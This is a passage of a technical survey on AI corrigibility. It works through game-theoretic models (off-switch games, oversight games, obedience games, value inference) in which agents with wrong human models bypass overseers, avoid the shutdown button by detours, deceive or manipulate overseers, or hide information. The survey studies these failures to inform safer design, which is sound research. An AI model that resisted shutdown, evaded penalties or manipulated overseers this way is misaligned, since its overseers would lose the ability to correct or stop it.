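In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) considered normally distributed beliefs and the noisy-rationality rule unrealistic. They instead allowed any distribution of beliefs and modeled an overseer who picks the better option with a given probability. Because game theory normally assumes rational players, they treat the overseer as a rational player who has the overseer's real preferences with probability p and exactly opposite preferences otherwise.

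*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls it artificial to model mistakes as opposite preferences, since people who make mistakes are not trying to make things worse for themselves. It instead models a person who reasons as well as their limited abilities allow. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) avoids opposite preferences by using separate probabilities for whether the person acts rationally and which option they prefer. The objection makes no difference to the calculation here, because an overseer with two options can make only one wrong choice.

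To derive the value of waiting, let q be the probability that the action is good, G its average benefit when it is good, and H its average harm when it is bad. Suppose the overseer is right about good actions with probability r₁ and about bad ones with probability r₂. Waiting brings the benefit when the overseer correctly approves a good action, and the harm when the overseer wrongly approves a bad one:

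value of waiting = q r₁ G − (1 − q)(1 − r₂)H

Acting at once is worth qG − (1 − q)H. Subtracting this from the value of waiting shows that waiting is better when (1 − q)r₂H > q(1 − r₁)G, meaning that the expected harm the overseer prevents exceeds the expected benefit the overseer blocks.

These five numbers are enough only if the overseer is equally reliable for large and small stakes, although Wängberg and colleagues present them as enough for any pattern of human error. Suppose good actions are worth 1 or 19 with equal probability, and the overseer guesses at random about the small ones but always approves the large ones. The overseer is right 75% of the time, so the formula gives a good action under review a value of 7.5. The real value is 9.75, because the overseer makes mistakes only on actions worth 1. A robot that scores its overseer by the share of correct decisions could therefore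 undervalue an overseer whose errors are mostly trivial.

The earlier action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise, so acting has an expected value of 4. If the overseer is right with probability p in both cases, waiting has an expected value of 7p − 3(1 − p), or 10p − 3, so the robot waits only if p is above 0.7. Because the possible gain and loss are equal in size, 0.7 is also the probability that the robot's own best guess is right, so the robot defers only to an overseer more reliable than itself.

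Suppose the overseer is right 90% of the time, but only 60% of the time in the robot's model. The robot values waiting at 3 and acting at 4, so it acts. Waiting would have been worth 6, so the robot loses 2. In the reverse case, the robot expects the overseer to be right 90% of the time when the true rate is 60%, so it waits and loses 1. The first mistake is also harder to discover, because a robot that bypasses its overseer never sees the decisions that would show how reliable the overseer is.

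A robot that underrates the overseer may switch itself off instead of bypassing the overseer. If the bad outcome were −50, acting would be worth −8 and waiting would be worth 22p − 15. A robot that put p at 0.6 would expect waiting to be worth −1.8, so it would switch itself off. If the true p were 0.9, it would forgo an expected value of 4.8 but leave the overseer in control.

### The same error in the game and in a penalty

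In the off-switch game, the robot uses its model of the human to estimate the value of letting the overseer decide. If the robot then waits, the actual overseer decides, and the model has no further effect. In a shutdown penalty, the model's forecast replaces the decision the overseer would make without the robot's influence.

The overseer who is right 90% of the time can illustrate both uses. Suppose designers add a shutdown penalty with λ = 10 and take honest waiting as the baseline. The overseer shuts the robot down by correctly stopping a bad action or wrongly stopping a good one. The total probability is 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p), which is 0.34 if p is 0.9 and 0.46 if p is 0.6. Disabling the switch lowers it to zero. The robot could instead make every action look good, and the overseer would then shut it down only by mistake, with probability 1 − p.

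| Quantity | True model (p = 0.9) | Wrong model (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting at once | 4 | 4 |
| Value of waiting | 6 | 3 |
| Penalty for disabling the switch | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Penalty for making every action look good | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The wrong model makes waiting look worse than acting, so without a penalty the robot bypasses the overseer. Adding the penalty would deter this robot, because the model makes the penalty for disabling the switch larger than it should be. But the penalty for deception falls to a quarter of its correct size, because the overseer's decisions are close to random in the model and so hard to influence. For an agent with its own task reward, underrating the overseer would mean a smaller penalty for avoiding shutdown by deception than by disabling the switch.

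### What the overseer cannot see

All the results so far assume that the overseer knows everything relevant to U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and shows that a robot can have reason to avoid oversight even when the overseer reasons perfectly and both want the same outcome.

In the main example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot knows only whether the deletion code is legacy, written for 1.0, or modern, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running compatible code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Legacy code fails harmlessly on 2.0, for a payoff of -1, while modern code crashes 1.0, for a payoff of -5.

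If the robot always waits, the person refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The average result is 1. The two do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person then approves modern code on 2.0 and refuses it on 1.0, for an average of 1.75, which is higher than any other pair of strategies achieves.

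The robot's beliefs about what the person knows are therefore part of its human model, and they can be wrong too. Suppose the person can see both the code and the version. Always waiting would then be worth 2, because the person would approve exactly the compatible code. A robot that believed the person couldn't see the code would run legacy code without waiting and average 1.75.

Garber and colleagues prove that when one side's information adds nothing to the other's, the better-informed side can make every decision without loss. The robot therefore loses nothing by always waiting for a person who knows everything it knows, or by never waiting for a person whose information it already has. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the robot wait less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot does best by always waiting if the person can see only the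 first digit. If the person can see the full number, the robot does best by running one of the two kinds of code without asking. The average result rises from 1 to 1.33 because the person's extra knowledge allows a better division of labour, which here involves less asking.

Communication removes the problem if the robot can tell the overseer everything it has observed, since it can then always wait without loss. Limited communication may not help. In some of the paper's games, adding a single possible message changes the best strategy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

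Waiting is valuable partly because it gives the overseer information. In the file example, the overseer can infer from a request for approval that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also studied people who ignore this clue. Giving such people better information can make the joint result worse, so a robot might do better by telling them less. The paper treats ignoring the clue as a simple form of bounded rationality and cites experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps ahead about other players.

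These results concern a single decision in which the robot and the person share a payoff, and asking the person does not itself reduce it. The robot avoids shutdown because doing so raises that payoff, so the person is better off by the paper's measure. Garber and colleagues still see reason for concern, because a payoff function may not capture everything the person prefers.

### Reasons to limit what the overseer sees

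A robot that leaves the decision to a person can still choose what the person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked when an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would hide information, and found three incentives to do so.

One incentive arises when the assistant knows something that it can't say. In the paper's example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the rest of the system. It removes the incompatible ones from the list, so the person sees fewer versions but makes a better choice. This incentive disappears if the assistant can tell the person which versions work, although Emmons and colleagues note that real messages take effort to read and people can misunderstand them.

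An assistant may also hide information to learn what the person wants. When someone chooses between two similar computers, the choice reveals little about which of two very different types they prefer. The assistant can test that preference by making one of the computers look like the other type. It does not need to do this if it and the person can send each other messages, or if the person is willing to signal the preference through an otherwise minor choice.

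The remaining incentive comes from human error. A person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so the person values that setting at 4, the average. A perfectly rational person would do equally well with either document, but a noisily rational person errs more often when little is at stake. At a noise level of 1, the person averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The manual does worse because the person learns from it when only 1 unit is at stake, and then picks the wrong setting 27% of the time.

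The advantage depends on the noise level. At a noise level of 2, the same calculation gives 3.52 for the summary and 3.71 for the manual, because a noisier person benefits more from knowing when 7 units are at stake. An assistant that assumed a noise level of 1 when it was 2 would withhold the manual and make the person's decisions worse, while its model predicted that it was helping. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every noise level, some game exists in which the best assistant hides information. An assistant whose only fault was assuming the wrong noise level could therefore hide the wrong things.

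They also simulated a choice among five products. The person saw one attribute of each product, the assistant saw the other attribute of two of them, and the assistant could hide products from view. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, in effect making the choice itself. With a more rational person, hiding that many wasted what the person knew. In this simulation, an assistant that overestimated the noise would take over a decision the person could have made well, just as a robot that overestimates it bypasses its overseer in the off-switch game. The simulated people follow the noisy-rationality rule, and the paper leaves tests with real people to future work.

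### Oversight games of 2025 and 2026

In the original game, the overseer always considers whether to switch the robot off if it waits, but real overseers can't check everything. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a longer task in which, at every step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

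The agent also doesn't need an explicit model of the human at the start. Both players learn from a shared reward that falls with each unsafe action, each question and each act of oversight. In a gridworld with lava, which was absent from the agent's original training, the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of learning. The players asked and oversaw about half the time at first, and 28% of the time by the end. The simulated human could recognize danger but knew nothing about the task, and corrected the agent by picking a random safe move.

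Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the human does not lose. The result depends heavily on those conditions. When both players have the same reward, it follows immediately, because anything that raises the agent's reward raises the human's. If each player's reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. With the gridworld's γ of 0.99, that is 400κ, so small differences between the two rewards could permit a large loss.

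Learned deference can also depend on who the agent trained with. In a second experiment, a language model played the human in office-style tasks such as granting guests access to a smart lock. An agent that had learned when this partner was worth asking might misjudge a person who pays less attention or makes different mistakes.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) uses the same choices to show how a robot might fail to report a danger. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing, which the human operator can't see. The retrieval is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so the retrieval seems worth 49 on average. An operator who does not treat a question from the robot as a warning will therefore approve the retrieval.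 The robot predicts this, and asking carries a penalty of 100, so it goes ahead without asking and the load falls.

If the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, a question is enough to stop the retrieval. The failure therefore depends on whether the operator takes questions as warnings, and a robot could be wrong about that. Tong's robot thinks there is an even chance that the operator would want to stop a hazardous retrieval. If such operators do understand the warning but the robot assumes that they don't, it loses an average of 320 by staying silent each time it finds a hazard (half of 840, minus the 100 it would lose by asking). If the robot instead assumes that they understand when they don't, it loses only the 100 for a useless question. With these numbers, a robot unsure how operators interpret its questions should ask if it thinks the chance that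 they understand is better than about one in four.

A shutdown penalty based on the same wrong model would not correct this. Even if designers included an honest warning in the baseline, the model would predict that the operator approves the retrieval with or without it. The predicted probability of shutdown would be the same in both cases, so the robot would receive no penalty for its silence.

In Tong's repeated version of the game, the operator may learn from accidents that the robot's proposals are dangerous. The robot can also give up some utility to ask questions before the operator has started responding to them, so that the operator takes the hazard seriously in the next round. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a game in which the human sends the robot a shutdown instruction together with information about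 preferences, so the robot doesn't have to infer from other choices whether the human wants it to stop.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds a penalty to a version of the game of Garber and colleagues. The penalty relies on a test of whether the agent would end up off if it waited and the human replied "off". The agent can answer this without predicting what the human would choose, so errors in p or β do not affect the result. However, the test covers only interference with the switch, so an agent that persuaded its overseer never to press a working switch would still pass.

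## Obedience games in which the agent's model is wrong

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty about the overseer's values as given. In practice, a robot would have to learn those values from the overseer's orders, and its model of the overseer might exclude the truth.

### Following orders or inferring values

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which the overseer orders an action at every step and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Both want the same outcome, but only the overseer knows what makes an outcome good. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, which for a delivery robot might include speed and distance from pedestrians. The robot estimates the weights from the orders it has received. The overseer is noisily rational, and β is the noise level, as in this report.

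A robot that always obeys does exactly as well as its overseer's orders, while one that infers the weights and then picks the best action can correct some of the overseer's mistakes. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot making the best use of the orders never does worse, on average, than an obedient one, and that it follows every order only if the overseer is perfectly rational. As it learns, it ends up following only the orders that are best, and it gains value by disobeying the rest. When the overseer makes more errors, the robot can gain more in the long run, but the gain takes longer to achieve because each order reveals less about the weights.

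These results assume that the robot's model is correct. If the robot has the wrong noise level, the effect depends on how it estimates the weights. The robot in the proof combines the orders with its prior beliefs. Suppose it starts out 70% confident that continuing is 2 units better than shutting down, and 30% confident that continuing is 2 units worse. The overseer, whose noise level is 1, orders a shutdown. With the correct noise level, the robot's probability that shutdown is better rises from 30% to 76%, and it stops. If it assumes a noise level of 4, the probability rises only to 41%, so it carries on. A second order would raise it to 54% and stop the robot, if there were still time.

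A maximum-likelihood robot ignores its prior beliefs and picks the weights that make the orders most probable. It would stop at the first order under either noise level. Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong noise level never changes what this robot does. Doubling the assumed noise doubles every estimated weight, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

The same cancellation could protect a shutdown penalty. The forecast probability of shutdown depends only on the ratio of U to β, so if the agent estimates U from the overseers' past decisions by maximum likelihood, its error in U offsets its error in β. The bus agent's forecasts went wrong because it did not estimate U this way. But the errors cancel only if overseers are as noisy when deciding on a shutdown as they were in the decisions the agent learned from. Ghosal and colleagues found that noise varies with the task, so designers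 can't assume the noise will match.

### Orders that the robot's model cannot explain

A maximum-likelihood robot is at least as obedient to the overseer's first order as any other robot that acts on estimated weights. It obeys that order as long as some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one available.

Some orders fail this condition. In an example from the paper, three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on each of two features. The middle action can never be the best choice, because any weights that rank it above one of the others rank the remaining one higher still. If the middle action is switching off, a robot with this model will never follow an order to switch off, however it estimates the weights. The overseer may have a good reason for the order, such as a smell of burning, but the robot's model has no feature for it.

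Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models had too few or too many features. A robot with missing features disobeyed more often than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct model, and still reached the maximum possible gain in the long run. The paper therefore advises designers to include too many features rather than too few. That advice applies to features whose weights the robot learns, so it wouldn't justify the imagined response to a green header in the bus example, where the strength of the bias was fixed in advance.

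The paper also proposes a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks each time whether it would have complied had that been the first order it ever received. A maximum-likelihood robot with a good model should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it would not have, it obeys permanently. For example, suppose a robot chooses among ten actions and knows only one feature, which is unrelated to the overseer's reasons. Only the actions with the highest and lowest scores on that feature can ever be best under the robot's model, so the model will fail to explain about eight orders in ten. In the simulations, a robot that used its first ten orders for this test did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

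*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) describes an error that this test would miss. (Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, is a general setting in which an agent shares a person's goal and learns it from the person's behaviour.) Suppose the agent's model treats two actions as one, and the agent always performs the worse of the two. The overseer keeps ordering the better one. The agent predicts every order correctly, so it passes the test, but it performs the worse action forever. If the better action is shutting down, the agent never obeys orders to shut down.

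A consistent bias could also pass the test. The test counts orders that no values would explain, but an overseer who is always swayed towards one kind of action looks like someone who values it.

### A sign error in the reward function

Carey's main examples are games in which the agent may have the wrong reward function. The agent chooses between a safe route, worth 1 to the overseer, and a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The overseer knows which, and the agent can learn it only from the overseer's orders. The agent works as intended with probability 0.9. Otherwise, its reward function contains a sign error that turns the possible loss into a gain, so it believes the risky route is worth either 2 or 54. The agent does not know that such an error is possible.

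Since 2 and 54 are both more than 1, the faulty agent takes the risky route whatever the overseer orders. In half of the faulty agent's games, or 5% of all games, the route is really worth −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even with the best possible results in the other 95% of games, the average is −1.05.

If the overseer orders a shutdown, worth 0, partway along the risky route, the faulty agent treats the order as evidence about what the overseer wants. Its reward function wrongly values continuing at 2 or more, so it assumes a rational overseer would never stop it. The only explanation left is a random order, which its human model allows for less than 1% of the time, so the agent mistakes a correct order for a human error. A random order is equally likely whether the route is worth 2 or 54, so the agent learns nothing from it and carries on.

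### Hard-coded obedience and the way around it

Carey next considers an agent whose designers have hard-coded it to shut down when told to, whatever it believes. The overseer can now order the safe route and then order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one anyway. A working agent follows the first order and earns 1. A faulty agent ignores the first order but must follow the second, and earns 0. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. An overseer who allowed the risky route when it was worth 2 could raise this to 1.45.

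Hard-coding works only if the agent reaches the point where the overseer can stop it. When Carey adds a detour around that point that loses no reward, the faulty agent takes it and the average is negative again. Under its model of the overseer, the agent doesn't expect a rational order to stop, but it allows for a random one. The overseer has four possible orders at that point and gives a random one less than 1% of the time, so the agent puts the chance of an accidental shutdown at no more than 0.25%. It values the rest of the route at 28 on average, so avoiding the button is worth at most 0.07 to it, which is enough to justify a detour that loses nothing. If the agent assumed that overseers gave random orders 20% of the time, the detour would be worth 1.4, so overestimating how randomly humans act makes an agent more willing to avoid the button.

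The same error would distort a shutdown penalty. An overseer who follows the plan above stops every agent that reaches the button, so the detour lowers the probability of shutdown from 1 to 0. With λ = 10, the penalty should be 10. The faulty agent forecasts a shutdown probability of at most 0.0025, so it calculates a penalty of at most 0.025 for a detour that it values at 0.07. If the detour also earned the agent 1 unit directly, λ would have to be above 400 to deter it. If the agent forecast the overseer's orders correctly, any λ above 29 would be enough.

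Designers could try rewarding the agent for shutting down. In one of Carey's games, a reward of 100 makes both working and faulty agents shut down, so the overseer gets a payoff of zero from either.

Another game makes the reward for shutting down equal to what the agent would have expected from continuing after it reached the button, a simple version of an approach called utility indifference. The agent then doesn't expect to lose anything by shutting down, so a small change in the reward for taking the detour decides the outcome. If the detour reduces the agent's reward by 0.01, the faulty agent goes past the button and shuts down when told to, so the overseer can again average 0.9. The agent takes the detour if it adds 0.01 instead, and then no plan gives the overseer a positive average. Carey thinks a small gain is as realistic as a small loss, since the agent might find another use for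 the button's parts or computing power.

Designers could instead make the agent exactly indifferent between all routes, but its preferences would no longer determine what it does. They could tell it to defer to the overseer whenever it is indifferent, but it would defer at every button, which defeats the purpose of letting it act on its own. Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

### Errors about rewards and errors about people

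In these games, the agent is wrong about the reward function but right about human rationality. It correctly assumes that overseers rarely give random orders, but it mispredicts their orders because it is wrong about what they want.

Errors about rationality can have different effects in the same game. An agent that has the correct reward function but assumes so much noise that it ignores every order takes the safe route, because the risky one is worth −24 on average. An assumed bias is more dangerous. If the agent believed that overseers always order the opposite of what they want, it would take the risky route exactly when told not to, and lose 50 in half of all games.

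Some of Carey's conclusions do apply to errors in the human model. One is that an agent cannot learn to correct an error if its model rules out the possibility of that error. The theorems about the off-switch game and Milli's robots assume that the agent's beliefs allow for the truth. An agent that assigns no probability to a sign error will never discover it, however many orders it receives, and neither will it discover a bias that is missing from its human model. Carey mentions that wrong prior beliefs and wrong discount rates could also cause such failures.

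The case for hard-coded obedience also applies here, since an agent that must obey doesn't need a correct model once the order arrives. But the agent may still prevent the order from arriving, which remains a weakness of this approach. Carey concludes that a shutdown button should depend on a small, simple piece of software that designers can verify separately. The rest of the agent should have no incentive to remove this software, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the agent's reward function and beliefs are wrong.

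The average of 0.9 holds only if the overseer always gives the right order. If the overseer failed to stop one faulty agent in five, the average would fall to 0.42. It would be negative if the overseer failed to stop more than three in eight.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt build this dependence on the overseer into the three conditions that their proposed agent has to meet:

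- Obedience means shutting down on request. It extends to any other agents that the agent has created, and to requests that would never arise in the normal course of events.
- Vigilance means that the overseer asks for shutdown whenever it is needed, given what they know. An overseer may ask too often, so one who always asks is vigilant.
- Caution means that shutdown does no harm on average. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

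An agent that meets all three conditions does no harm on average. When shutdown would be better, a vigilant overseer asks for it and an obedient agent complies. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The overall result is therefore at least as good as immediate shutdown, and a cautious agent ensures that immediate shutdown would not be harmful.

*Human Control* also shows why obedience and vigilance have to be certain. If there is any chance that the overseer fails to ask for shutdown when needed, or that the agent disobeys, the overseer might have values under which that one failure is arbitrarily bad. When both conditions hold, the agent remains at least as good as shutdown even if the overseer's values or behaviour change, provided the overseer stays vigilant.

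An agent's obedience does not remove the need for vigilant overseers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that an agent can leave its off switch alone and wait for approval and still make people worse off on average. The paper's proposed agent waits even for overseers who make mistakes, but the proof that it benefits them assumes they are vigilant.

Carey and Everitt's constrained-optimization algorithm picks the highest-reward policy that meets the three conditions. For every policy the agent could follow, it needs the probability that the overseer will be vigilant, the probability that the agent would shut down if asked, and the average value of shutdown to the overseer. Both probabilities must be 1, and the average value must not be negative.

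The agent has to get the probability of vigilance from a human model, because that probability describes how the overseer would behave under policies the agent hasn't tried. A noisily rational overseer sometimes fails to ask, however much is at stake. If the agent models the overseer this way, the only policies that pass are those under which shutdown is never needed.

Even when the estimate is perfect, the constraint allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. A vigilant overseer may still want such an agent to continue. The agent might also manipulate someone into being vigilant, if its other actions made up for the harm.

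### Two overseers that an agent could confuse

An appendix to *Human Control* describes two overseers who respond differently to the same manipulation. Each is equally likely to want a shutdown, task 1 or task 2. If the agent leaves them alone, they ask for what they want. If it manipulates them, the first overseer asks for the option one place after the one they want, and the second asks for the option two places after. In both cases, the list returns to the start after task 2.

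An agent that knows which overseer it has can reverse the distortion and work out what the overseer wants. The last column of the table shows what happens if the agent assumes it has the first overseer but has the second.

| Overseer wants | First overseer asks for | Second overseer asks for | Mistaken agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 1 |
| Task 1 | Task 2 | Shutdown | Task 2 |
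| Task 2 | Shutdown | Task 1 | Shutdown |

Shutdown is worth 0, the right task 1 and the wrong task −1. Manipulating the overseer adds 1 to the value of the right task. An agent that obeys without manipulating the overseer gets 1 in two cases out of three, for an average of 2/3. An agent that manipulates the overseer and correctly reverses the resulting distortion in the overseer's requests averages 4/3, so an agent confident in its human model will manipulate. If that agent has mistaken one overseer for the other, it does the wrong task in two cases out of three and averages −2/3. The obedient agent averages 2/3 with either overseer because it doesn't need to know how manipulation would distort their requests.

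Carey and Everitt report the figure of −2/3, but their printed formula gives an average of 0 because it adds the bonus for manipulation to wrong tasks too. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, repeats both the formula and the figure. The payoffs used here, with the bonus only for the right task, reproduce all the reported results. With the printed formula, the mistaken agent would still do worse than the obedient one, but no worse than shutdown.

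A shutdown penalty would miss this manipulation even if the human model were perfect. Both overseers ask for shutdown a third of the time, manipulated or not, so the overall probability doesn't change. The manipulation changes who asks, so to detect it, designers would have to compare the probabilities separately for each thing the overseer might want. An overseer who wants shutdown always asks for it if left alone and never asks after the manipulation. These overseers are a third of the total, so the average fall in probability is 1/3, and the penalty with λ = 10 would be 3.3.

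### A wrong estimate of vigilance

The constrained-optimization algorithm would reject the mistaken agent's policy as disobedient, because the agent does task 2 when asked to shut down. But a wrong estimate of vigilance can still lead an obedient agent into harmful manipulation. For example, suppose the bonus for manipulation is 1.5 instead of 1, and the agent again assumes the first overseer but has the second.

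The agent considers manipulating the overseer, doing task 1 when asked for task 2, and shutting down in reply to any other request. According to its model, an overseer who wants shutdown will ask for task 1, and the agent will shut down. The overseer therefore never has to ask for a shutdown to get one, so the agent estimates the probability of vigilance at 1. It expects to earn 2.5 in one case out of three, an average of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for leaving the overseer alone, so the algorithm chooses manipulation.

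In reality, an overseer who wants shutdown asks for task 2 and gets task 1. Because that overseer needed to ask for shutdown and didn't, the true probability of vigilance is 2/3. The average result is −1/3. This is a case of missed manipulation, and a correct estimate would have excluded the policy. With that estimate, the algorithm would still have manipulated the second overseer, but it would have interpreted the requests correctly and averaged 0.83.

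A wrong estimate can also forbid something harmless, which is the constraint's equivalent of a false penalty. Suppose the agent's first step is only to introduce a clearer request form. The form adds 0.5 to the value of the right task and does not distort anyone's requests, so an agent that used it and obeyed would average 1. But the agent's model predicts that the form will shift requests by one place, as manipulation does with the first overseer. Someone who wants shutdown would then ask for task 1, someone who wants task 1 would ask for task 2, and each would get what they asked for. In this prediction, both would be better off with a shutdown but neither asks for one, so the estimated probability of vigilance is 1/3 and the algorithm rejects the policy. The agent keeps the old form and averages 0.67.

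Carey and Everitt doubt that designers could apply the algorithm directly, since designers won't fully know the overseer's true values, but suggest that other methods might come close. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the overseer, the agent could explain the consequences of its plans, and researchers could inspect its internal workings for signs of lying. To make the agent cautious, designers could use penalties that favour small or reversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short because the theorem requires vigilance to be certain.

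Designers might accept 95% instead, but they would then lose the guarantee and depend on the assumed noise level again. Suppose that letting the agent continue is 3 units worse than shutting it down. Overseers with a noise level of 2 ask for shutdown 82% of the time, so the agent's policy should fail the test. But a model with an assumed noise level of 0.5 predicts 99.8%, so the policy passes.

Vigilance also requires constant supervision, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge may be impractical. Obedience doesn't require knowing anyone's values, but designers still have to define what counts as shutting down. Abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has handed its work to other agents might achieve nothing.

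## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal an overseer's values

To check whether its overseer is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, an agent needs to know the overseer's values, which it would normally infer from the overseer's behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of observed behaviour can identify those values unless the agent also assumes something about how people choose.

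### Planners and rewards

The proof models a person as a reward and a planner. The reward is what the person wants, written as a number for each action in each situation. The planner is how the person turns a reward into a complete set of decisions, including all their good sense, errors and biases. An observer sees only the decisions, so any pair of planner and reward that would produce them is a possible explanation of the person.

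According to Theorem 1 in the paper, any reward can explain any pattern of behaviour. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed decisions. Suppose the bus agent's overseers shut it down whenever its report mentions a brake fault, and otherwise let it run. Each row of this table predicts their decisions perfectly.

| What the overseers want | How they choose | What an agent serving these values would do |
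|---|---|---|
| Safe buses | Sensibly | Keep the brakes in repair |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule | Anything |
| To do exactly what they do now | Perfectly | Leave their decisions alone |
| To do anything except what they do now | Always the worst option | Reverse every decision |
| Dangerous buses | Always the worst option | Damage the brakes |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three rows degenerate, because they merely copy the behaviour into the planner or the reward.

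The agent in the paper already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has no more behaviour to observe. This makes the problem worse than other kinds of unidentifiability. Some ambiguities are harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes neither the person's behaviour nor their preferences. Others disappear if the observer watches a perfectly rational person in enough different environments.

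An agent that knows nothing about the reward can't choose a policy that rules out a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, for any policy, there is some reward under which the agent loses at least half as much as it possibly could. For example, if the overseers might want the agent either on or off, it can limit its worst expected loss to half the maximum by tossing a coin, but it can't do better.

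### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the explanation.

By this measure, the degenerate explanations are almost as simple as the simplest explanation of the overseers' behaviour. A program for the simplest explanation already computes their decisions, and a few more lines turn those decisions into any of the degenerate explanations. Reversing both the overseers' values and their way of choosing takes only two minus signs, so "dangerous buses" is about as simple an explanation as "safe buses".

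A small difference in length is not enough to rule out the longer explanation. One standard method halves the initial confidence in an explanation for every extra bit of program. If the minus signs add two bits, the reversed explanation starts with a quarter of the weight of the sensible one. An agent considering only those two would assign a 20% probability to the overseers wanting dangerous buses. Further observations would never change that figure, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

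Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, so choosing the simplest explanation would rule it out. One reason is that it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The true explanation also has to specify what counts as rational, which people disagree about. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about a well-known puzzle of risky choice after hearing an argument.

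The paper conjectures that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, and this is the weakest part of the case. The arguments show that the true explanation is complex, but not that a simpler one exists. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program for it might simulate the values and reasoning behind it. In that case, the degenerate explanations would be slightly longer than the true one. The result about reversed values does not depend on the conjecture.

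Other definitions of simplicity don't seem to solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate explanations among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate explanations in the table, but it would allow a mixture that copies the behaviour into the planner for some situations and into the reward for the rest.

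### Normative assumptions

People judge one another's values and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation. For example, to classify the bus overseers' response to a green header as a bias, the agent has to assume that people don't care about a header's colour for its own sake. This is obvious to a person, but it does not follow from the record of decisions.

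Horter and colleagues need such an assumption to determine which judgements look biased and should get less weight. Economists also rely on assumptions of this kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that nobody can recover a person's preferences, beliefs and discounting (how much less they value later outcomes) from choices alone. A common assumption is that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This would be a poor assumption for shutdown, since an agent that deceives its overseers makes their beliefs wrong. If overseers keep a faulty agent running because it hid the fault, anyone who makes this assumption will conclude that the overseers don't mind the fault.

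Researchers can also start from situations where they already know the reward, as Ghosal and colleagues did to measure noise. A player serving in a game presumably wants to win, so the player's choices show what the player believes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses using such cases to learn how behaviour depends on reward. Designers could similarly run shutdown drills with a known right answer, though overseers might err differently when the decision is real. *Human irrationality* points out that people's answers about what they value may also be biased, so it tests its methods on simulated people whose values the researchers set.

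Knowing how a person reasons might reveal values that their behaviour leaves unclear. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet against Bob while holding a very strong hand. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even stronger. Her call fits both explanations, although the two rewards are exact opposites in this situation. If Alice were a computer program whose variables meant what their names suggest, an observer could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but nobody can yet read an overseer's brain in this way.

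### Three overseers who never press the button

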